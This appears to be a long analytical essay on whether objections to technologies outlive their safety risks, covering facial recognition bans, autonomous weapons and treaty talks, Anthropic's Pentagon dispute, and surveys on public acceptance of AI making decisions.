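Reuters reported in May 2022 that rising crime and lobbying by developers of facial recognition were threatening bans on the technology (*U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*). California did not make its temporary ban permanent, according to CPO Magazine.

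| Restriction | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Outlasted the 2022 repeals, but police asked neighboring forces to run searches |
| California, temporary ban for police body cameras, 2020 | Expired at the end of 2022 |
| Vermont, near-total ban, 2020 | Loosened in 2021 for investigations of child sex crimes |
| New Orleans, 2020 | Replaced in July 2022 by a law allowing limited searches |
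| Virginia, ban on local police use, 2021 | Ended in July 2022 |
| Amazon, one-year pause, 2020 | Extended in 2021 with no end date |
| Microsoft, no sales to US police, 2020 | Extended in 2024 to one of its newer AI services |

In New Orleans, homicide reports rose 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the city's ban on facial recognition (Reuters). The council did so despite objections that the software was biased and removed people's anonymity in crowds, according to Biometric Update's *US local and state leaders push for police use of facial recognition*. The mayor said it would "take dangerous criminals off our streets."

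The new law still forbade using the software as a "surveillance tool". Officers got around this through Project NOLA, a private organisation with some 5,000 cameras, the newer of which can recognise faces as people walk past. The police used this network secretly for two years, and it played a part in dozens of arrests. In 2025, after the *Washington Post* revealed the arrangement, the council considered authorising live recognition. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that opponents warned this would help federal immigration agents. The council declined, but *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails suggesting that some officers kept using it.

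Stanley, an ACLU analyst, argues that this case is unusual. Many American police forces use facial recognition to identify a suspect from a photograph, but hardly any scan crowds. Tampa tried scanning crowds in 2001 and gave up because the system identified nobody the police were looking for. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar systems, but realised how much opposition they would face and never turned them on. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* lists six states that ban indiscriminate live recognition, including Virginia and Vermont, which had both loosened their wider restrictions. Federal agents are less restrained. In 2025 immigration officers began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people they stopped.

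### Live cameras in Britain

British police have gone much further with live scanning. In an independent study of London trials, published in 2019, researchers could confirm only 8 of 42 matches. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from about 3.1 million faces, a lower rate than the second one in the stadium example. Eight of the ten people were Black, but ten is too few to measure bias precisely, and the proportion depends partly on where the police put the cameras.

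From October 2025 to March 2026 the force tried cameras mounted on street fixtures in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to extend the cameras to the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted the force to stop using the cameras until Parliament passed a law. It also cited racial bias and a man police had wrongly arrested.

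In November the government promised a law, a watchdog and compulsory testing for bias. It was also spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The Home Office credited Croydon's cameras with arrests and reported a 10.5 percent fall in crime there, but gave no comparison with similar areas. It also said police had used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival and had arrested seven. The technology may have identified the other 79 accurately, but police found no reason to arrest them. Many Londoners would approve of the stops anyway, which helps explain why objections on privacy grounds have trouble winning support.

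### The European Union's limits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The Act treats searches of recorded images more leniently, as a high-risk use with its own safeguards. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras.

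The Act's preamble mentions biased errors, but it also says that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from protesting. The ban has no accuracy threshold, so it would still apply to software that never made a mistake.

### Privacy, accuracy and crime

The ACLU, EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Big Brother Watch still campaign against facial recognition on privacy grounds, and most of them also cite evidence of errors. In November 2026 British civil liberties groups called live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to a headline on TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner called it intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026),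 without mentioning accuracy. But he welcomed the planned law as a way for police to use it lawfully.

Public support for the objection is weaker. In a Pew survey from late 2021, 46 percent of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad and the rest were unsure. The British government's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reports strong support for police use and a wish for stronger safeguards. It drew on a survey of 3,920 adults and a public consultation, which people with strong views are more likely to answer. Most people seem willing to accept the technology with limits, so campaigners have had more success with rules on its use than with complete bans.

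In law, the objection to facial recognition has narrowed, as the objection to IVF narrowed to the treatment of embryos. Opponents have lost ground on searches for suspects, but the EU and several American states still restrict live scanning. Privacy advocates can still win local votes on other surveillance tools. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove cameras that read license plates after several members changed their minds (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

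Crime politics and lobbying explain the American repeals better than improved accuracy does. The best programs had already made their largest gains by 2018, before any city passed a ban, and the repeals clustered in 2022, when politicians were worried about murder. Officials in New Orleans talked about crime, not new test results. But repeal might have been harder if the software had still failed as often as Tampa's did.

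Accuracy probably mattered more in Britain. London's police could hardly have scanned millions of people with software whose alerts were mostly wrong, and the government now uses test results to defend the expansion. Accurate software made live scanning practical, but American police could get it too, and most of them still don't scan crowds.

Crime is only a partial explanation. Homicides in New Orleans fell steeply after 2022, but the council did not bring back its ban. Once detectives had the software, the police could keep it unless the ban's supporters won a new vote.

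## Autonomous weapons as unreliable or as wrong in principle

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The person who switches it on may limit where, when and what it attacks. Remotely piloted drones don't meet this definition, because a pilot picks the target and fires. Some ship defenses have met it for decades, because they shoot at incoming missiles automatically. Few people object to those defenses, and the dispute is mostly about weapons that attack people.

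A detective who gets a false match from facial recognition software can still check the suspect's alibi. An autonomous weapon leaves no time for such a check, so its errors and the absence of a human decision both matter more.

### Arkin's reply to the reliability objection

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, a rule called proportionality. The reliability objection is that machines cannot make either judgment.

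A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. Many fighters wear no uniform, and a farmer may carry a rifle. A camera can detect the rifle much more easily than what the person intends. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because no formula gives the number of civilian deaths that destroying a bridge would justify, and experienced officers disagree about such cases.

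Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, replied that machines only had to do better than soldiers, who often behave badly. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He supported a moratorium until machines could meet the standard, as did many opponents of autonomous weapons, but he hoped the moratorium would end.

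His reply is a prediction, and it has gaps. If the weapon misclassifies the farmer as a fighter, the governor will allow the attack. Enemies will also try to fool the weapon, whereas few pedestrians try to fool a robotaxi. Nobody can measure how well a machine judges proportionality without first agreeing on the right answers.

Even if Arkin turns out to be right, the public may not find out. Waymo has to report its crashes to a regulator, but armies seldom publish a full count of the civilians they kill, and outsiders often can't reach the site of an attack. The people who raised the objection are unlikely to take an army's word that its weapons are reliable, so they may never consider the problem solved.

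### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked in a 2013 report whether it would still be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no level of technical skill could justify using them.

Heyns thought killing by autonomous weapons was probably wrong in principle. He argued that a machine treats the person it kills as a set of data. Nobody has considered whether to spare that person, who can't appeal to anyone's mercy. The philosopher Peter Asaro made the related legal argument that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has weighed the reasons for it, even if the machine hits exactly the right target.

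The best answer to the dignity objection is that killing with ordinary weapons is no more dignified. A gunner who fires a shell at people 20 kilometers away never sees them, and they can't plead with the gunner. A soldier who kills out of hatred doesn't respect the victim's dignity either. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, a ban would protect the dignity of those killed but lead to more deaths, and most civilians would presumably prefer a lower risk of being killed.

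Heyns's supporters can reply that the gunner, unlike a machine, made a decision and has to live with it. That matters if conscience restrains soldiers, but then the argument again depends partly on results. The purely moral version still stands, though it depends on an intuition that some people don't share. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey, who opposes these weapons, warned in 2019 against basing the case against them on dignity alone.

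### Responsibility and easier wars

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, because the programmer didn't foresee it, the commander couldn't control it, and punishing a machine is meaningless. He thought a war could not be just unless someone was responsible for the deaths in it.

A government could close much of this gap with a law that holds the officer who launches the weapon responsible for what it does, as an owner is responsible for a dangerous dog. Human soldiers also often escape punishment. After an American gunship hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges.

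Better performance would also reduce the number of wrongful deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and courts can fairly blame someone for 30 of the deaths. Machines doing the same work wrongly kill 20, and nobody is to blame for any of them. The number of deaths with nobody to blame falls from 70 to 20. But the families of those 20 still have nobody to put on trial, and an army that never faces trial has less reason to fix its weapons.

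Critics also fear that governments will go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. This is closest to a distributional objection, since it concerns who bears the danger of war. More reliable weapons would strengthen the objection. The usual answer is that cruise missiles and piloted drones already spare the attacker's soldiers, so a ban on autonomy would come too late. But piloted drones still need pilots, and if one person could launch a thousand autonomous drones, a government would need far fewer people to agree to fight.

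### The campaign for a treaty

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch and other groups launched in 2013, has used all of these arguments together. On its website, the campaign warns of legal, moral and humanitarian risks, with separate pages on racial bias and "digital dehumanisation". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Stanciuc (2026) put the responsibility argument in a headline, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

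Coalition members agree on a demand for "meaningful human control", which the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated in November in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Members who doubt the weapons' reliability want a human there to catch mistakes, while those who object on principle want a human to make the decision. Both groups can support the phrase without settling how much control is meaningful.

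The ICRC's 2021 proposal separates the objection that autonomous weapons are unreliable from the objection that they are wrong in principle. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people. Engineers might one day make a weapon predictable enough to escape the first ban. The second ban has no performance threshold, so it would still apply to a weapon that targets people, even if it never hit a civilian.

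Opponents of a treaty have used Arkin's argument too. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that autonomous technology could reduce harm to civilians.

### Geneva, November 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Before a week-long conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters halfway through the conference.

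*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking anything stronger, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists also said that drones able to strike on their own had already been used, though not widely.

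The objection therefore has organised defenders and support from many governments, but no treaty of its own. The lack of a treaty doesn't show which argument is weak, because a single determined country could have blocked a treaty based on any of them. Supporters could leave the consensus forum, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. They would probably get a treaty sooner that way, but without the countries building the weapons.

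### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes Claude, a model that US defense agencies have used since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

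Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on February 26, 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He gave different reasons for the two restrictions.

| | Mass surveillance of Americans | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | "Incompatible with democratic values" | Today's models are "simply not reliable enough" |
| Possible value | None mentioned for surveillance at home | "May prove critical for our national defense" |
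| What is missing | Laws that keep up with AI | Reliability, oversight and "proper guardrails" |
| Offer to the Pentagon | None | Joint research to make the systems more reliable |

Anthropic's opposition to autonomous weapons was therefore conditional. Amodei did not call them wrong in themselves, and he offered to help meet the condition. He made the same case in emails to the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

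Other statements sound more like objections in principle. Anthropic said that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree. But refusing to sell a product likely to kill people by mistake could also be a deeply held value. Amodei went further in a January essay, calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Greater reliability would not ease that worry, because it would make the weapons more useful to a tyrant. The February statement barely applied this concern to weapons.

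If models become reliable and the guardrails exist, the reasons Anthropic gave in February will no longer apply. It never promised to supply the weapons at that point, and Amodei wrote only that the two uses should not be in its contracts "now", so the company could still refuse later on other grounds. But it would have to state those grounds, and the Pentagon could fairly ask why it had not heard them before.

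The statement also gives no figure for how reliable is reliable enough and doesn't name who would decide. The court record suggests that the Pentagon would have most of the evidence about reliability. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each Claude model before military use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

### The Pentagon's answer and the courts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth hardly disputed the reliability claim. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. After Anthropic refused his terms, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belonged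 to the military and "not a tech company". The government's complaint was about who makes military decisions, so a more reliable model would not have settled it.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". A Pentagon memo claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

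- In California, the district court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. It also found that Anthropic had no way to reach or change a model once the Pentagon was using it.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled for the government by 2 to 1 on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

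On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so. These rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are reliable or whether they are wrong in principle.

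The case produced its own safety coalition, whose members could all oppose the penalty without agreeing about the weapons. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from Catholic theologians, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

### Opinion in nine countries

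In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how much principled opposition affects public opinion. Their January 2026 survey, run by the polling company Ipsos, covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. The mildest was analyzing satellite images to find supply routes. The most extreme was a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". To measure principled opposition, the researchers asked how far people agreed with three statements:

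- Machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.
- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed when an attitude rose by one standard deviation, with the other attitudes held constant.

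| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for fully autonomous lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition barely affected people's views of military AI in general, but it reduced support for the one use it was about. Even for that use, a favorable view of AI mattered about four times as much. People who were more willing to use military force also supported military AI more. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, so did people who saw AI as risky. The researchers suggest that some respondents may want their own army to have a dangerous technology before an enemy does.

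The right-hand column comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. It may understate principled opposition, because the question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have troubled people more.

Jungherr and colleagues warn that they did not study opposition that depends on results. That would require questions that vary how well the weapon works, whether it is legal or how many civilians it harms. Their three statements also can't fully separate the two groups, since someone could call these weapons morally unacceptable because they expect them to kill the wrong people. None of the statements described a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

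## What decides whether an objection survives

Danger was a leading public argument in all seven cases. Doctors and engineers have since removed most of it from three of the technologies: anesthesia, in vitro fertilization (IVF) and ordinary laboratory work with recombinant DNA. Self-driving cars and facial recognition are partway there. Cloning, heritable gene editing and autonomous weapons are still too unreliable for anyone to tell which objections would outlast the danger.

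| Case | Main public argument | Reliability solved? | Organised defenders | Public support | Legal force | What replaced the old argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia in childbirth | Chloroform kills, and labor pain is useful | Eventually | Natural childbirth groups | Considerable sympathy | Almost none | Women's choice, hospital interference |
| IVF | Harm to the child | In practice, on little early evidence | Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups | 10% object to IVF, 43% to destroying embryos | No US federal money for embryo research | The status of embryos |
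| Recombinant DNA | An escaped organism | Yes, for ordinary laboratory work | Few | Hardly measured | Laboratory rules, limits on inherited human changes | Ownership, redesigning people |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Harm to the child | No | Religious groups, scientific societies | 86% call human cloning wrong, but most accept editing to treat disease | Bans in dozens of countries | Nothing yet |
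| Self-driving cars | Crashes | Nearly, on city streets only | Drivers' unions | Falling in San Francisco, steadier elsewhere | New York's rule that a person must be in the car | Jobs, local control |
| Facial recognition | False matches, especially of Black people | Only for the best programs and good photographs | Privacy groups | A minority | EU and some state limits on live scanning | Surveillance |
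| Autonomous weapons | Killing civilians by mistake | No | Stop Killer Robots, the Red Cross | Divided | No treaty | Nothing yet |

The change was more gradual than the last column suggests. Kass was already writing about embryos in 1971, and privacy groups objected to police tracking before *Gender Shades* appeared. Opponents mostly had these arguments from the start and relied on them more as the argument about danger weakened. Natural childbirth is the exception, since its campaigners developed a new argument decades after Meigs.

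As with IVF and facial recognition, the objections that survived were usually narrower than the original ones. The laboratory rules for recombinant DNA are unusual because they outlived the fear that produced them. They are easy to follow, and nobody has much reason to campaign against them.

### Five possible causes

An objection can't outlive a danger that is still there, so only five of the seven cases can test what helps one survive.

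| | Visible beneficiaries | An institution that holds the principle | A part to oppose separately | A group that loses income | New uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia in childbirth | Yes | No | Normal labor | No | No |
| IVF | Yes | Yes | Surplus embryos | No | Donated eggs, surrogacy |
| Recombinant DNA | Only later | No | Inherited human changes | No | Gene therapy, embryo editing |
| Self-driving cars | Where they run | No | Trucks, deliveries | Drivers | Trucks, deliveries |
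| Facial recognition | Hardly any | Yes | Live scanning | No | Live scanning |

Of the possible explanations, the visibility of a technology's beneficiaries fits the record best. The parents of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, were easy to sympathise with, and Alabama's legislators protected IVF clinics within weeks of a ruling that interrupted patients' treatment. Drivers' unions kept the law they wanted in Massachusetts and New York, where few voters had ridden in a robotaxi, and lost ground in San Francisco, where many had. Facial recognition fits less well, because crime victims rarely know whether software helped catch their attacker. Several American jurisdictions still lifted their bans because voters were worried about murder.

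The effect of an institution that holds the principle is harder to test. Organised defenders are one of the three kinds of survival, so it would be circular to say that an objection kept them because it had an institution. But institutions can still be tested for whether they help an objection survive in opinion and law. In 1978 the Catholic Church could not persuade most American Catholics to oppose IVF, so its effect on opinion was modest. The anti-abortion movement did help keep federal money away from embryo research. Sinsheimer and Chargaff had no such movement behind them, and their broader doubts about genetic engineering left almost no trace in law.

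When one use of a technology can be separated from the rest, legislators can forbid it and leave the popular use alone. They did this with the limits on embryo research, inherited changes and live scanning. Meigs also objected to a separable use, but his objection failed because many patients wanted relief during normal labor. Being able to separate a use seems to help an objection only when few people want that use for themselves. A separable use is also easy to identify afterwards, when we know which restriction lasted.

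Only the drivers lost income, but one case can't establish that this was the cause. New uses of a technology can reopen an argument, as embryo editing did with the one over inherited genetic changes. New uses also help people who oppose a technology only until it is shown to be safe, because a robotaxi's record on city streets is little evidence that a driverless truck is safe.

The causes overlap too much in these cases for us to separate their effects. Five causes that are each present or absent make 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. IVF had four of the five causes, so we can't tell from its history which one made the embryo objection persist. Survey researchers have an advantage because they can change one factor and hold the rest constant.

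### 940 occupations

In October 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School published *Performance or Principle*, a study of which jobs Americans think AI should take over. They surveyed 2,357 adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes a survey in which each person saw ten randomly chosen occupations, with titles and descriptions from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. For each occupation, they said whether AI should assist workers with the main tasks and whether it should do those tasks instead of them. They answered first for AI as it was at the time, then for an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and cost much less.

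Friis and Riley found that 30.0 percent of occupations had majority support for full automation with AI as it was, and that the share rose to 58.3 percent with better and cheaper AI. They wrote that this near doubling suggests "that most resistance is contingent on perceived capability."

Counted by occupation, most of the resistance remained when AI became better and cheaper. At the start, 70 of every 100 occupations lacked majority support. Of those 70, 28 (40 percent) gained it and 42 did not.

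The measure is crude, though, because it records only whether a majority supports automating a job. A rise in support from 10 to 45 percent would count as no change, even though about a third of the public had changed its mind, while a rise from 49 to 51 percent would count as a change. A fair test of the paper's claim would count the people who switched, and the result could support or contradict the claim.

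Friis and Riley also measured principled objections directly. Their scale of moral repugnance has seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another concerns whether people would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing the job. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral midpoint. They called an occupation repugnant only if the whole 95 percent range around its average lay above 4, permissible if the whole range lay below 4, and ambivalent if the range included 4.

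Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI* reports that people considered about 12 percent of occupations morally repugnant to automate. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and search marketing strategists 2.31. Therapists were also off limits. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* adds artists, athletes and funeral directors, and reports that 94 to 96 percent of respondents supported AI as a tool for human workers. People who objected to AI replacing clergy were apparently content for clergy to use it.

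If all the repugnant occupations were among the 42 in every 100 that still lacked majority support, the other 30 lacked it without clearly repelling anyone. The paper's claim holds if those 30 count as contingent, because 58 of the original 70 would then qualify. But better performance did not win majority support for those 30. Some respondents may have been thinking about unemployment, which is a distributional objection, and the second question strengthened that worry by making the AI much cheaper. The survey changed performance and price together, so its results don't show whether supporters trusted the better machine or liked the lower price, or whether opponents doubted the machine or feared being undercut.

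The survey's totals are more reliable than its lists of jobs. It produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, and with so few, chance alone can shift a job's support by about 20 percentage points either way. A job is labeled "repugnant" only if its entire margin of error lies beyond the midpoint, which is less likely with a small sample because the margin is wide. The true share of jobs that most people want to protect on principle could therefore be higher than 12 percent.

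People may object to AI in particular tasks rather than across a whole occupation. Downes and her colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One academic used it to find the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer let it extend an existing promotional image but not create a whole show poster. Both opposed a particular use while accepting another, much as legislators singled out embryos and live scanning.

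### Do absolute opponents mean it?

Researchers who ask only opponents this question find much firmer objections. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's results because it describes a minority. If 30 people in 100 oppose a use and 20 of them would do so regardless of its benefits, those 20 are two thirds of the opponents but only a fifth of the public.

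The opponents' behavior matched their answers. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that people whose moral opposition was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42 percent less. This opposition preceded the behavior by as much as 573 days. The researchers also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralized slightly more than vaccines or genetically modified food.

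Genetically modified food has produced the longest argument about whether absolute opponents of a technology mean what they say. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) found that 64 percent of Americans opposed it. Of those, 71 percent agreed that governments should prohibit it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", so 45 percent of the whole sample were absolute opponents.

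Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Perceived risk predicted support for regulation better among absolute opponents than among other opponents (a coefficient of 0.56 against 0.41), and it explained about 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. If absolute opponents really ignored consequences, perceived risk should have had little to do with their support. Gray and Schein argued that people are bad at predicting how they would react in a world very different from their own. Opponents who think modified crops cause cancer are asked to suppose that they don't, and many reject the supposition.

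*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* tested this in five studies. Many apparent absolutists had misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers explained the question more carefully and screened out people who still could not answer, absolutism fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which the food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

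The dispute hasn't ended. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people and classed 81 percent of American opponents, 87 percent of German ones and 93 percent of French ones as indifferent to consequences. These opponents were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it, so their survey answer does identify a distinct group. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) had reported that opposition responded specifically to moral counterarguments, which would be odd if people cared only about safety.

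Both camps may be describing the same people. A woman who can't imagine a safe modified tomato will want a ban at any stated level of risk, and will also rate the actual risk as high. With enough help imagining one, she might turn out to be a conditional opponent. But until she believes the tomato is safe, she will vote like an absolute opponent, and a regulator's report may not be enough to convince her.

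### When the machine performs better

Experimenters can also tell people how well a machine performs and see whether they accept it. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray did this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In nine studies, they described life-changing decisions and told participants that either a person or a computer had made them. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5.

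| Decision | Outcome | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Average of a success and a failure | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Success made the decision more acceptable whoever had taken it, but it didn't close the gap. The computer that saved the child scored slightly lower than the doctor whose patient died. (Those two figures come from separate experiments with slightly different descriptions, so the comparison is rough.)

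Participants saw the computers as poor at thinking and almost incapable of feeling, which accounted for much of the gap. Giving the medical computer an expressive voice and a claim to emotions did not make it more acceptable. Limiting it to advising a doctor helped more. When 100 people could choose who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer.

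The last study directly tested the effect of performance. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's still 75, 72 percent chose the computer. So a large majority chose the better performer once the difference was large and obvious. The other 28 percent preferred the doctor even though that meant 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions. Some must have objected on principle, though others may have doubted the figures.

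Bigman and Gray then ran the study again with each participant rating only one decision maker. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average. The computer's higher success rate had won over most people in a direct choice, but it made no significant difference when people rated the computer alone. Overall, people rated the doctor higher than the computer. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers, which allows the kind of direct comparison that worked in the study, but most people hear about a robotaxi after a crash.

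Newer experiments suggest that better performance changes beliefs less than one might expect. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) assigned people to an AI with either high or low accuracy. Those in the low-accuracy condition were more inclined to think that AI did worse than the average human, but by about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. People can also prefer a human when performance is identical. *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes research in which people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones that gave the same advice.

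Objections also depend on the machine's role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of AI that enforces moral rules people have already agreed on, such as a clothing company's ban on forced labor among its suppliers. Participants rated the AI more favorably than a human doing the same job, because they thought a human might have ulterior motives. They objected much more to a machine deciding what is right than to one checking whether people had done it.

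In the broadest study, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, from romantic relationships with robots to criminal sentencing. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, those five qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were, and each improved the prediction beyond what the other four could do.

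Better engineering would mostly change the first two. A flawless AI judge might still seem unnatural, and nobody would be any more accountable for its sentences. The study captured a single point in time, so it doesn't show how much acceptance would change if risk fell. It does suggest that risk is one of several objections, and that the others would remain if it were removed.

### "Immoral and therefore dangerous"

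People who think an act is wrong in itself also tend to think it does harm. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, attribute this to moral coherence, a tendency to adjust factual beliefs to fit a moral judgment. People are uncomfortable believing that something is wrong but works well, and they can change their estimate of how well it works more easily than their sense that it is wrong.

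Liu and Ditto surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching schoolchildren about condoms. They asked first whether each policy was right or wrong regardless of its results, and then about its results. On all four issues, people who thought a policy inherently wrong also expected it to do more harm and bring fewer benefits, and very few said it was wrong but effective.

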